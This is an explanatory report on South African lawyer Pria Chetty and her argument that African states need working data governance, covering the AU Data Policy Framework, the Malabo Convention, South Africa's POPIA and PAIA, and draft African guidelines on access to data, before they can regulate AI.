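# Pria Chetty on data governance and African readiness to regulate AI

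## Pria Chetty's career and the African agreements on data

Pria Chetty is a South African technology lawyer and, since 1 July 2025, the Executive Director of Research ICT Africa (RIA), a digital policy think tank in Cape Town. She has worked on data law for about two decades, in private practice, in consulting and as an adviser to international bodies. She argues throughout her recent work that African states need functioning data governance before they can govern AI well. Data governance means the laws, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, use, share and benefit from data, whether personal or not.

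Data governance matters to AI regulation because developers train AI systems on data, and public agencies and firms then feed them more data to make decisions about people. A state that has no rule on who may reuse clinic records, or that cannot enforce its existing privacy law, will struggle to enforce rules on AI. In April 2025, Chetty (2025) reflected in *Global Summit on AI in Africa* on how data governance had emerged as a critical theme at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda. The piece's subtitle describes data as a "strategic imperative for AI potential". At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy, she pointed to fragmented legislation, weak enforcement and too little attention to the people who use digital services, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance*.

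### From Chetty Law to Research ICT Africa

Chetty founded a technology law firm, Chetty Law, in 2007. The accounting and consulting group PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) announced on 1 August 2011 that it had bought the firm. Naidoo (2011) reported in *PwC buys technology law firm Chetty Law* that PwC saw rising demand for legal advice as new laws began to regulate the web, social media and smart devices. Chetty later headed PwC's technology law practice for Southern Africa, according to *Pria Chetty*, a speaker biography from ICEGOV, a conference series on electronic government.

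By July 2013 she was working for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, on a project to harmonise technology law in sub-Saharan Africa. In *Presentation Data Protection Law/Policy*, Chetty (2013) explained to Rwanda's ICT ministry that a data protection law is meant to give effect to the right to privacy, keep up with commercial technology and electronic government, and bring countries' approaches into line. AI was not yet the issue, but she was already concerned about mismatched national laws, a problem she raised at the Internet Governance Forum twelve years later.

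She also founded EndCode, a firm that advised technology multinationals, start-ups, governments and non-governmental organisations on technology law and policy. While she was there, she and her colleague Alon Alkalay wrote a chapter on Namibia for *Privacy and Personal Data Protection in Africa* (Finlay, Yilma and colleagues, 2021), published in May 2021. That November, when she was still EndCode's Africa regional director, she gave a short interview to Google's marketing site, *1 Minute With … Pria Chetty* (Think with Google, 2021). She said that privacy laws "have to keep up with innovation, but it's almost impossible". She thought the best lawmakers could do was follow new uses of data with a balanced law that protects privacy and leaves room for innovation. She added that leadership on the subject was a matter of political will.

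Before joining Research ICT Africa (RIA), Chetty also headed policy and programmes in education, skills and digital matters at the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, and ran the digital policy and regulation practice at Genesis Analytics, a South African consultancy. The start and end dates of both jobs are uncertain. Her biography on RIA's website lists her past employers as Genesis Analytics, the British ministry, EndCode and PwC. This appears to be reverse chronological order, which is consistent with every date established by other sources. If so, she joined the ministry after November 2021 and Genesis Analytics after that. While at Genesis Analytics, she was finishing a doctorate on access to government data.

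RIA's board named Chetty Executive Director Designate in January 2025, and a six-month handover followed. Her predecessor, Alison Gillwald, had founded RIA and led it for more than twenty years. Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July* (2025) records that Gillwald gave up all executive functions on 1 July and stayed on as a Distinguished Fellow. The board designed the transition for continuity, so a good deal of what RIA publishes under Chetty comes from programmes that Gillwald began.

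Research ICT Africa (RIA) does research and advises governments, regulators and regional bodies. Its five areas are digital inclusion, data governance, digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as identity, payments and data exchange), AI and other advanced technologies, and democracy and technology. Most of its traceable funding comes from abroad. In its submission to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, RIA listed among its donors Canada's International Development Research Centre, the Swedish and German development agencies (SIDA and GIZ) and the Gates Foundation, and said the views were its own, not the donors'. The list dates from Gillwald's time as director.

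Chetty's current outside seats, as RIA gives them, are:

- commissioner on the UN AI for Good Global Commission;
- member of the Global Council of the International Fund for Public Interest Media;
- co-chair of the MAP-AI Global Policy Working Group on Context-driven Infrastructure;
- member of the Labour and Economy Steering Committee of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups.

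These seats are evidence of her standing and let her be heard in global forums, but they carry no regulatory power. Her July 2026 statement to the UN's Global AI Governance Dialogue carries none either.

### The AU Data Policy Framework

When Chetty and RIA talk about data governance for the whole continent, they usually have in mind the Data Policy Framework of the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states. In February 2020 the AU's Executive Council, made up of the members' ministers, adopted a ten-year digital strategy and told the AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, to develop a continental data policy. The Council endorsed the resulting framework at its session of 2–3 February 2022, and the AU published it on 28 July that year, according to powerlaw.africa's *African Union publishes the AU Data Policy Framework* (2022).

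The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) covers far more than privacy. Its scope takes in personal, non-personal, industrial and public data, on the ground that most African lawmaking up to then had dealt with personal data alone. Seven principles guide it:

- Cooperation: member states exchange data and make their systems work together.
- Integration: data flows within Africa, and states remove legal barriers to it.
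- Fairness and inclusiveness: the benefits reach all Africans, with attention to people whom technology has pushed to the margins.
- Trust, safety and accountability: data systems are secure and answerable to the people whose data they hold.
- Sovereignty: African countries build the capacity to manage and govern their own data.
- A comprehensive and forward-looking approach: rules encourage investment, skills and infrastructure.
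- Integrity and justice: collection and use are lawful, and nobody uses data to discriminate unfairly.

The Framework makes an economic case for using data. One person's use of a dataset does not use it up, and data gains value only when someone processes it or combines it with other data, so locking it away is wasteful. The Framework bases its case for protection on unequal power, since a few global platforms hold much of the world's data and the harms fall unevenly between and within countries. It concludes from both arguments that regulation must go beyond ordinary privacy law, because individual rights to privacy and information are necessary but "will not be sufficient to ensure more equitable and just outcomes". States should also regulate to open up access, for instance through open data standards, competition rules, and portability, meaning a person's right to take their data from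 one provider to another. For protection, the Framework recommends national privacy laws, limits on collection and use, and independent, well-resourced data protection authorities.

Where the two aims conflict, the Framework tends to favour the use of data. The integration principle lets states restrict flows within Africa "subject only to necessary security, human rights and data protection", so whoever wants a restriction has to justify it. The Framework also lists data localisation rules, which require data to be stored or processed inside the country, among the continent's weaknesses because they obstruct a single African digital market. IAPP's *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization* (2023), a summary from the privacy profession's trade association, highlighted the Framework's distinction between sovereignty and localisation, since a country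 can govern its data without keeping every server at home. The seven principles are not ranked, however, so a health ministry could appeal to sovereignty to keep patient records at home while a neighbouring state appealed to integration to pool them for research.

This leaning helps to explain why the Framework appeals to companies. At the same 2025 session where Chetty spoke about weak enforcement, Kojo Boakye of Meta called for harmonising African data laws through the Framework and warned against over-regulation. Harmonised rules lower a multinational's costs whether or not anyone enforces them, whereas Chetty was complaining partly about the lack of enforcement.

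AI is a small part of the document, which the Council endorsed nine months before ChatGPT was released. The Framework groups AI with quantum computing and blockchain as a field for research. More importantly for Chetty's claim, it warns that many Africans never use the services that generate training data, and that automated decisions may discriminate against people whom the datasets leave out or under-represent. It also predicts that AI will strain legal systems that handle privacy, competition, cybersecurity and intellectual property separately.

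None of this is binding, and states have nothing to sign or ratify. The Framework offers "principle-based guidance" for states to adapt to their own conditions. AU documents call this domestication, which means putting a continental agreement into a country's own laws and institutions. Under the Framework, countries are expected to meet its demands gradually, according to their means. Some of the wording sounds stricter, as when the principles say what member states "shall" do and the foreword says that African countries agree to set up the necessary mechanisms. AfricanLII, a database of African law, files the African Union Commission's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) as a policy, under soft law. King'ori, Quee and Dorwart, in *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*, also read it as guidance and as a blueprint for several years of work.

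### The Malabo Convention

The AU has an older agreement on data that is binding, the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, which its Assembly adopted on 27 June 2014 in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. The Malabo Convention covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime, and it requires the states that join to set up data protection authorities (Digital Watch, *African Union adopts Malabo Convention*).

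The Convention binds only the states that ratify it, and it took nearly nine years to get the fifteen ratifications it needed to take effect. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, and the Convention came into force thirty days later, on 8 June, as powerlaw.africa's *African Union* (2023) had projected. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* noted that Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia had not ratified it.

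The African Union's (2024) official status list, issued on 8 July 2024, shows that 16 states had ratified the treaty. Another 13 had signed without ratifying, which signals an intention to join but does not commit them to the treaty's duties, and 26 had done neither. South Africa, which signed in February 2023, was among the 13. Later counts differ: Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gave 16 in October 2025, while Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* (2026), a campaign page in favour of ratification, gives 20. Four more states may have ratified in between. The figure of 16 is the one supported by a named and dated entry for every country, and even with 20 ratifications most of the continent would remain outside the treaty.

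Chatham House blames the treaty's design for the slow uptake. The treaty covers three subjects, whereas African countries have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection, with different definitions of cybercrime and different standards of evidence. A government that supports only two of the three parts has to accept the third as well. Youth Democracy Cohort, which campaigns for more states to ratify, also acknowledges that the Convention has no mechanism to monitor whether members comply, does not define a personal data breach, and does not require transparency about algorithms.

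So the treaty binds only a minority of states and was written with older technology in mind, while the Framework is addressed to all 55 but isn't binding. The two are meant to work together. The Framework urges every state that has not ratified Malabo to do so "as soon as possible", as the first step towards common rules on processing data, and lists ratification among the things a government can do even with little money or technical capacity. In October 2025 the vice-chairperson of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights was still pressing governments to ratify, as allAfrica's *Gambia* reported.

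### RIA's part in the Framework, and Chetty's

RIA helped develop the Framework, though accounts differ on how large its role was. According to Research ICT Africa's own account, *African Union Data Policy Framework*, the AU Commission commissioned it in 2021 to support the work. GIZ, a German agency that is also one of RIA's donors, paid for that support. RIA gave technical assistance to the task team that the Commission had convened to write the text. After the endorsement, it helped with an implementation plan, which was to include a tool for assessing states' capacity and a checklist for monitoring progress. Vellum's *Data Policy Framework for Africa* (2021), a Kenyan account written during the public consultation, gives RIA a larger role, describing it as "spearheading" the process. The Framework's acknowledgements give RIA less prominence, crediting the Commission's own officials with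 preparing the document, listing contributors from some dozen other bodies, and thanking GIZ and RIA for "financial and technical support".

The safest reading is that RIA helped draft a text that belonged to the Commission and ran a consultation on it. Even this role matters when RIA recommends the Framework to governments, because RIA helped make it and has since been paid to help carry it out.

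Chetty did not contribute to the Framework through RIA. She was at EndCode in 2021, while RIA was assisting the drafters, and she became director almost three and a half years after the Executive Council endorsed the Framework. She is not among the more than two dozen people named in the acknowledgements.

Chetty advised the AU on data protection at some point before she joined RIA, according to her RIA and ICEGOV biographies. Both also credit her with leading work on model frameworks and on national laws and policies, but they do not separate her work for the AU from her work for the ITU. Neither dates the AU post or names an AU treaty, policy or guideline that came out of it, so they do not connect her with the drafting of the Malabo Convention or the Framework.

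The ITU project for which Chetty addressed the Rwandan ministry in 2013 also produced a model data protection law for the Southern African Development Community (SADC), the regional bloc to which South Africa belongs. According to MISA, the Media Institute of Southern Africa, that model informed most of the data protection laws in the region. ITU's *Republic of Namibia* lists two missions to Windhoek in April and July 2013 to turn the SADC models into national law. Chetty was an expert on the project, but these accounts do not record whether she wrote any of the model law.

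## How South African privacy and access-to-information law prepares for AI

The AU's agreements leave the detailed rules to national law, and South Africa's are mostly in two statutes. The Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA) governs what organisations may do with information about people. The Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 (PAIA) gives people a right to see records held by the state and, in narrower circumstances, by companies. An AI developer is subject to POPIA when it uses people's data and can use PAIA to request data from the government. Chetty discussed privacy law in her 2021 interview and wrote her doctorate on PAIA.

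### What POPIA requires

POPIA puts its duties on the "responsible party", the body that decides why and how to process personal information. Processing means almost any use, from collecting information to merging or deleting it. The responsible party has to meet eight conditions:

1. Accountability: it answers for compliance from the moment it plans the processing.
2. Processing limitation: it needs a legal ground, such as consent, a contract, a public duty or a legitimate interest, and may use no more information than the purpose calls for.
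3. Purpose specification: it collects information for a specific, explicitly defined purpose, and deletes or de-identifies it when it no longer has grounds to keep it.
4. Further processing limitation: any new use has to be compatible with the original purpose.
5. Information quality: it takes reasonable steps to keep the information complete and accurate.
6. Openness: it tells people what it is collecting and why.
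7. Security safeguards: it protects the information and reports breaches.
8. Data subject participation: people can see the information about them and ask for corrections.

Stricter rules apply to "special" information, which includes health, race, biometrics and political views. Nobody may process it unless an exception applies.

The Information Regulator oversees POPIA and PAIA. It takes complaints, investigates, orders organisations to change what they do, and can impose administrative fines of up to R10 million. It can also issue codes of conduct for sectors, exempt an organisation from some of POPIA's conditions for processing personal information, and authorise the use of special personal information in the public interest.

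### Where POPIA reaches AI and where it stops

POPIA does not mention AI, but its duties don't depend on the technology. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *South Africa* (2025), a survey of AI in criminal justice, concludes that they should apply to AI tools. A bank that trains a credit model on its customers' accounts needs a legal ground for doing so and has to show that the training is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. The same conditions apply when it runs a new applicant's details through the finished model.

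Section 71 of POPIA deals directly with automated decisions. It protects people from decisions that have legal consequences for them, or affect them substantially, and that are based solely on automated processing meant to build a profile of them. The profile might concern their creditworthiness, health, location, conduct or performance at work. A clear example is a computer rejecting a loan application because of a score. The section makes an exception for contracts, if the organisation has granted what the person asked for or has protected their interests, which includes explaining the system's logic and letting them respond. It also exempts decisions under a law or code of conduct that has its own protections.

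The word "solely" weakens section 71 of POPIA. Msibi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability and Data Protection in South Africa*, argues that an organisation can avoid the section by having an employee give the machine's recommendation a trivial review. The organisation also does not have to tell people that a machine made the decision, so they may never know they could contest it. Msibi adds that the Regulator has issued no guidelines on how section 71 applies. The article wrongly lists explicit consent as an exception. POPIA has no such exception, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Leipsig compares with section 71 in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*, does.

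Other gaps come from the scope of the Act. It protects identifiable living people and, unusually, identifiable companies, but excludes information that an organisation has de-identified so that nobody can trace it back to them. Developers can therefore train a model on weather readings, traffic counts and properly de-identified medical records without POPIA applying. The Act also gives less protection to information that people have deliberately made public, such as in posts. A developer need not collect it directly from the person or show that the new use is compatible with the original one, but still needs a legal ground. A foreign developer that does all its processing abroad may fall outside the Act.

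Groups have no rights of their own under POPIA. Suppose a developer trains a diagnostic model on de-identified records that include few rural patients, and the model then misses disease more often in rural areas. The developer hasn't misused anyone's personal information, so POPIA gives those patients few grounds for complaint, and they would have to turn to equality law.

POPIA may also not cover some of the most consequential uses of AI. It does not apply when public bodies process information to detect or prosecute crime, to the extent that other legislation provides adequate safeguards. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a police system that uses AI with fingerprints, faces and iris scans to identify suspects. The justice department reported using it on more than a million accused people in 2023/24. How far POPIA protects them depends on whether other laws provide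 adequate safeguards.

### Chetty on privacy law

Think with Google published an interview with Chetty in November 2021, about four months after the one-year grace period for organisations to comply with POPIA ended. She spoke about African privacy law in general and mentioned neither POPIA nor AI. Her audience was marketers, and she had previously headed the regulation council of IAB South Africa, an advertising industry body.

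POPIA's history only partly supports Chetty's view that lawmakers can at best follow innovation. Leipsig counts seven years of development before Parliament enacted it in 2013, and most of it took effect only on 1 July 2020. Roughly half of the wait came after the text was finished, and fast-moving technology does not explain that delay. Her remark that leadership in this field is a matter of political will fits it better. The Act could also apply to systems its drafters had not foreseen, because they wrote general conditions and avoided naming technologies.

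She also said that people need to understand how their data is used and who receives it. POPIA's openness condition largely matches this. But an organisation need not notify people when it uses their information for historical, statistical or research purposes, so a patient might never learn that her file was used to train a model.

### PAIA and Chetty's doctorate

Under PAIA, anyone can ask a public body for a record without giving a reason. The body has 30 days to answer and can extend that once, by up to another 30. If it doesn't answer in time, the request counts as refused. To get a record from a company, a requester must show they need it to exercise or protect a right. Ganey (2022), in *PAIA and access to information held by private parties*, found that courts seldom depart from a restrictive reading of that test, so PAIA is a poor way to find out what data a private AI developer has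 used.

An official must refuse a request on some grounds, such as when releasing the record would unreasonably disclose someone else's personal information, and may refuse on others, such as when handling the request would divert too much of the body's resources. If only part of a record must or may be withheld, the official has to release the rest. The public interest can override most refusals, but only where the record would reveal a substantial breach of the law or a serious and imminent risk to public safety or the environment, so the ordinary benefits of research don't qualify.

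PAIA requires public bodies to publish little unless someone requests it. They must publish a manual describing their records and list what people can get automatically, but they largely choose what goes on the list. Some publish more than they have to. *Open data and the public sector in South Africa*, a guide by the law firm Michalsons, cites the City of Cape Town's online portal, which has datasets on land, health and demography.

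Campaigners have wanted changes to PAIA for years. Mzekandaba (2021), in *South Africa's PAIA information law needs overhaul for digital age*, reported that Izak Minnaar, a founding member of the South African National Editors' Forum, called for them at a webinar hosted by the Information Regulator. The Forum and others have since drafted an amendment bill. Media Monitoring Africa's *PAIA Reform*, which presents the bill, acknowledges that PAIA was at first hailed as progressive but argues that it has at times frustrated the right of access to information it was meant to serve.

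Chetty's doctorate at the University of Cape Town, "Advancing Access to Government Data in a Data for Good Age through PAIA Reform", concerns the same statute. According to her Research ICT Africa profile, it examines how the access-to-information framework can enable "responsible access" to government data for public-interest use, within the legal and institutional safeguards that protect people's rights. The profile relates this to the wider question of which legal reforms would make open government data work in practice. It does not list the amendments she proposes or connect her thesis to the campaigners' bill.

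### The African guidelines on access to data

Chetty has also worked on access to data at continental level. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights monitors how states comply with the African Charter, the continent's main human rights treaty. In November 2024 it adopted Resolution 620, the *Resolution on Promoting and Harnessing Data Access*. In the resolution, the Commission urges states to make data from public and publicly funded bodies available by default, along with private data where there is an overriding public interest. It also told its Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression and access to information, Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, to develop standards.

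Only Research ICT Africa (RIA) credits Chetty with leading the development of the resulting guidelines. Other accounts credit a coalition. Media Rights Agenda's *African Alliance on Data Access Presents Draft Guidelines to Special Rapporteur* (2026) describes 15 months of work by the African Alliance on Access to Data, under Topsy-Sonoo's leadership, and does not name Chetty. RIA did take part. Its *Advancing the development of Data Access Guidelines through Resolution 620* (2025) records a workshop RIA convened in Johannesburg with the Alliance and others.

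When Topsy-Sonoo received the Alliance's fourth draft in February 2026, she said she would use it to produce her own version. The Commission then put a draft out for comment until 14 July, Topsy-Sonoo (2026) told its members in *Intersession Report*. It planned to consider adopting a version later in the year. Even if adopted, the guidelines would not be binding, though courts could use them to interpret the Charter.

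The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' draft guidelines on access to data (*Lignes directrices africaines sur la promotion et l'exploitation de l'accès aux données*, 2026) go well beyond PAIA on publication. Under the draft, states should put the Malabo Convention and the AU Data Policy Framework into national law, require public bodies to publish catalogues of their datasets, and release data in machine-readable formats. An independent body, preferably an information commission, should be able to order disclosure. Its power to punish would be weaker than that of South Africa's Regulator under POPIA, because no administrative authority could impose a fine without a court's prior permission.

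Companies would also have to share data that people need to exercise a right or that matters greatly to the public. They should normally anonymise personal data before sharing it and contractually forbid recipients from using it for unlawful surveillance or discrimination. A proposed code of conduct would require digital platforms to give researchers secure access to data, and would bar the platforms from suing researchers and journalists who automatically collect public data for legitimate purposes.

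The draft would require human rights impact assessments for AI systems in public services and let the public see the data in them. It also treats an identifiable group as a data subject, with a right to consent to the collection and use of its data. This partly fills POPIA's gap on groups, although the draft does not specify who would consent for a community.

### An illustration: clinic records for a diagnostic model

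In a hypothetical case, a university researcher wants chest X-rays and patient histories from public clinics in one province to train a model that detects tuberculosis. She sends the provincial health department a PAIA request and doesn't have to explain her purpose.

The first obstacle is practical. PAIA gives access only to existing records, so the department can argue that it need not clean, link and label thousands of files for her. It can also refuse if the job would take up too much staff time. Even if it agrees to try, the compulsory privacy ground applies because the files contain diagnoses alongside names. The department can then release only what remains after removing whatever identifies the patients.

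Removing the names may not be enough. Under POPIA, information counts as de-identified only if nobody can identify the person by a "reasonably foreseeable method", including by linking it to other information. An age, a visit date and a clinic in a small town might be enough to identify someone. Msibi points out that the Act does not specify whether this standard depends on the department's abilities or those of a third party with better AI. If the department also removes ages, dates and places, it may lose the medical history that the model needs.

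The researcher could instead ask for records that might still identify patients. POPIA's ban on processing health information has an exception for research that serves a public interest, if patients' privacy is sufficiently guaranteed. Reusing treatment records for research also counts as compatible with their original purpose if the researcher uses them only for research and publishes nothing that identifies anyone. A company that later wanted to turn the model into a product could not safely rely on the research exception.

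The request stalls here because POPIA allows the department to share the records but does not oblige it to. PAIA gives the researcher an enforceable right, but that right does not extend to the patients' personal information. An official who agrees to share the records might expose the department to complaints and a fine, while refusing carries little risk. The university could ask the Regulator to authorise its use of the health data, but an authorisation would not compel the department to release it.

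The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights proposes something closer to what she needs. Its draft includes a secure central system for patient data, a published map of every approval a project requires, and a single application covering ethics and access. Section 71 would apply only later, if a clinic let the finished model make decisions by itself, and not if a nurse used the result as advice and made the diagnosis herself.

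### Whether wider access weakens privacy

Patients give a clinic their details to get treated, and many have no other clinic to go to. Every additional user of their records adds some risk of a leak, and nobody can take back a dataset once others have copied it. AI adds to the danger because it has made re-identifying people by combining datasets much easier, as Msibi notes, citing European Parliament research.

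In the clinic case, access and data protection conflict, because the details that make records useful also make patients identifiable. The draft guidelines describe the two as complementary duties and say that states should not pursue either at the other's expense, which is too simple as a general claim. Supervised access is a better answer. If researchers train their models inside a secure system and take away only results that the data holder has checked, more people can use the records without more copies circulating. The privacy objection is much stronger against publishing individual records openly, even without names. Chetty's call for "responsible access" within safeguards is compatible with supervision, but neither her 2021 interview nor RIA's summary of her thesis discusses re-identification.

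Refusing access to data also has drawbacks. According to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, some have used data protection laws to block legitimate access to data of public interest. Even so, privacy advocates have reason to worry about parts of its draft. One clause would make disclosure duties "absolute" where access serves an overriding public interest, such as health. Another would let companies share personal data without anonymising it if the public interest requires the data in that form. MISA (2026) welcomed the draft but asked the Commission to clarify who is liable when third parties misuse data, and to require published impact assessments before large data projects begin. The Commission should also remove the word "absolute" before adopting the text, because it contradicts the draft's rule that officials weigh the harm of disclosure against its benefits.

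## What Chetty says African states need before they can govern AI

Two main sources record what Chetty thinks African governments lack. On 24 June 2025, a week before she took over at RIA, she spoke on a panel about data governance at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway, where she called data governance a tool for AI transparency and accountability. In February 2026 she and Scott Timcke, a senior research associate at RIA, published a five-page brief, *Strengthening Africa–India Digital Partnerships*, in a collection from CSEP, the Centre for Social and Economic Progress in New Delhi. In it they treat data governance as the base for AI that Africans build themselves. Neither source lists reforms that a state must finish before it passes an AI law.

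Both records of the panel are rough, but Chetty's points are much the same in each. Digital Watch's transcript labels her turns only "Participant 1", though the moderator calls her Priya. The official captions, IGF's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africa's Digital Future A Forum on Data Governance* (2025), come with a warning about errors. Kojo Boakye of Meta counts 13 African data protection laws in one version and 30 in the other.

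### How Chetty examines a country

The moderator asked her what governments struggle with most. She named laws that don't fit together, weak enforcement, departments that don't coordinate their work on data, and a shortage of both money and political commitment. She also spoke of structural inequality, since people need digital skills and data literacy to take part in the data economy. She then described how RIA works through a country, roughly in this order:

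1. Political economy and infrastructure: who has power over data, what systems exist and where the country stands.
2. Rights: whether people have rights to privacy and to information, and whether anything in the law could amount to a right to meaningful connectivity or to a share in the benefits of data.
3. Adequacy of the laws: whether the privacy and access-to-information laws are good enough, with recent emphasis on what public bodies must publish without a request.
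4. Mandates: whether regulators, ministries and standards bodies have the legal authority to do what the laws expect of them. She said that mandates often need changing or widening.
5. Users: whether anyone has considered what people want, how unequal their starting points are, and how they could take part and gain something.

Chetty puts legislation third, which is sensible, since South Africa has both laws and a working regulator, yet a researcher there could still fail to get usable clinic records. Sierra Leone's experience supports putting politics first. Its minister of communications, Salima Bah, told the same panel that her country had worked on digital policy for 20 to 25 years but had seen real results only in the last six or seven, after the president took it up and created dedicated institutions.

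Chetty was most critical on the last step. When the moderator asked whether the field was doing too little for users, she replied that the field wasn't doing it, and challenged the people in the room to ask whether their own discussions were any better. She did not say how to measure users' participation, so it is hard to tell when a state has done enough.

In her closing minute, Chetty proposed remedying weak oversight with better complaint mechanisms at the regulators and more cooperation between regulators, such as those for competition and information. She gave no example, but suppose a lending app copies a borrower's contact list and its terms deny her the loan unless she accepts this. The information regulator would handle the copying, and the competition or consumer authority might handle the terms. If they don't talk to each other, the borrower has to complain twice, and each regulator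 may assume the other is dealing with it.

This kind of cooperation matters even more if states follow her advice to widen mandates. Boakye described dealing with a new agency, an established regulator and a digital development body in the same country, each of which believed that data was its responsibility. Wider mandates would make this overlap worse unless someone also decides which body leads.

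### Laws, enforcement and money

Most African countries now have a data protection law. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counted 44 laws and 37 working data protection authorities in April 2026. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) gives 45 and 39, citing a report by Yellow Card, a stablecoin services company. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) counted only 35 laws six months earlier. The gap probably comes more from different counting methods than from new laws. Liberia has adopted a law since the April counts, according to allAfrica's *Pres. Boakai Signs Cybercrime, Data Protection Acts Into Law* (2026). At least seven countries have a law but no working authority to enforce it, according to CIPIT's figures.

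These numbers complicate Chetty and Timcke's claim in the brief that the AU Data Policy Framework and the Malabo Convention remain "largely undomesticated", for which they give no count of countries. The claim is fair for the Convention, since even on the highest count most AU members have not ratified it. But governments have been passing privacy laws without ratifying it. Liberia had neither signed nor ratified it by July 2024, according to the African Union's list, and a Ghanaian participant at the forum said that many African laws follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Framework is harder to judge because it covers much more than privacy. Chetty and Timcke are right that few states have adopted the continental agreements as such, but it would be wrong to conclude that most have no data law.

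Weak enforcement was a fair complaint in June 2025, but there has been some progress since. In July, a Ugandan court jailed a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent, the first criminal conviction under the country's data law. Nigeria's regulator fined the broadcaster MultiChoice about $500,000 for privacy violations. WeeTracker, following Yellow Card, presents this as a shift from adopting policy to enforcing it. A few prominent cases are weak evidence of a shift across the continent, but they show that some authorities can now punish companies.

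The evidence on funding comes mostly from people who want more of it. allAfrica's *Un parlementaire sénégalais plaide pour le renforcement des moyens des autorités* (2026) reported that Abdoulaye Tall, who chairs the law committee of Senegal's National Assembly, wanted more resources for Africa's data protection authorities. Naliaka's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (2026) reported that a policy brief for the Kenyan civil society groups Mzalendo Trust and Oxfam Kenya found funding gaps in data governance. The brief proposes that Kenya's data protection commissioner keep a set share of registration fees and fines, to depend less on the treasury. Fees are the safer source, because a regulator that depends on fines has a reason to impose them. Without comparable budgets for the regulators, nobody can say how large the shortfall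 is or where it is worst.

AI policy has a similar problem. Tech Labari found that only a few governments have dedicated multi-year AI budgets, and that most rely on donors or on general technology funds that officials can easily divert. It credits Kenya with a $1.1 billion budget. But parliament must still approve the money for a costed strategy each year, and it is unclear whether Kenya's 2026/27 budget contains a dedicated allocation.

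Chetty doesn't score or rank countries in the forum remarks or the brief, but others do. Tech Labari puts Egypt and Ethiopia at the top of its list, and the Global Index on Responsible AI compares countries using more than 100,000 data points, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reported that, in the index's 2026 edition, 79.5% of the AI governance indicators in Africa had no legal framework covering them. The same article lists institutional capacity, skills and infrastructure as the main obstacles, which is close to Chetty's diagnosis.

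### The disagreements on the 2025 panel

Bitange Ndemo, Kenya's ambassador to the European Union, wanted African states to abandon the Malabo Convention. He said nobody was implementing it and nobody could. More broadly, he complained that governments had regulated data before people had seen any benefit from it. Kenya had laid cables and trained people in digital skills, but had not taught villagers what data could do for them, such as helping a farmer work out how much fertiliser to use.

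Chetty spoke next and said that support for national data governance frameworks had to continue. That contradicts his order of events, but she mentioned neither him nor the Convention.

Ndemo has a point about the treaty. Kenya has its own Data Protection Act and has managed without the Malabo Convention so far. Its Cabinet approved the Convention in 2025, but Naliaka reported in September 2026 that the National Assembly still had not. Ndemo's case for regulating later is weaker. Companies collect data whether or not the public has seen the benefits, and if Uganda had followed his sequence, the lender's customers would have had no data law to protect them. A government can also show farmers something useful while it builds a regulator.

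Boakye warned against over-regulation. He cited Mario Draghi's report on Europe's economy, with a summary from Meta's own chatbot, as evidence that too many rules had held Europe back. He also said that some governments treat enforcement partly as a source of revenue. Chetty does not reply to him directly in either transcript. On another point, an audience member who works with the AU Commission told him that large technology companies tend to avoid the national processes where countries write their policies, and prefer platforms like the forum. Boakye said that Meta was willing to take part.

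So many of the index's indicators have no legal framework behind them that too much AI law is not usually the problem in African countries. Boakye has a stronger case about rules that differ between countries and agencies that overlap. Those costs fall hardest on small African firms, which can't afford a policy team like Meta's.

Bah responded to his point about revenue. She said a minister in a small economy sometimes sees no other way to get a large company to negotiate, and so chooses the most "draconian" option. She thought countries were moving towards the GDPR because Europe seemed to have found an effective way to control the companies. She spoke last, so Chetty had no chance to respond.

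Chetty's remedies only partly solve Bah's problem. Two regulators in Freetown that work well together still have little influence over Meta. Regulators from several countries acting jointly would have more. As a step towards this, Wakabi Wairagala said his digital rights organisation, CIPESA, is helping the East African Community draft a shared law on data governance. Chetty and Timcke also recommend joint approaches between countries, though they don't say who would enforce them.

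### From data governance to digital trade

In the brief, which is about cooperation between Africa and India, the authors argue that good data governance makes digital public infrastructure (DPI) trustworthy. In their account, DPI then gives local developers common platforms and relevant data, so they can build AI that suits local languages and economic conditions. With shared standards, they argue, African firms can use these platforms, data and AI to trade digitally without depending on foreign platforms. They also say that DPI is no "cure-all" and that its benefits depend on safeguards.

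India, their main example, fits the start of the chain badly because it built Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, and UPI, its instant payment system, before it passed a general data protection law in 2023. In the preceding chapter, Laveesh Bhandari writes that India had no long-term plan and that its rules came about as one rollout led to another. He concludes that rules and adoption have to keep pace with each other, which is closer to Ndemo's view than to a strict sequence with governance first.

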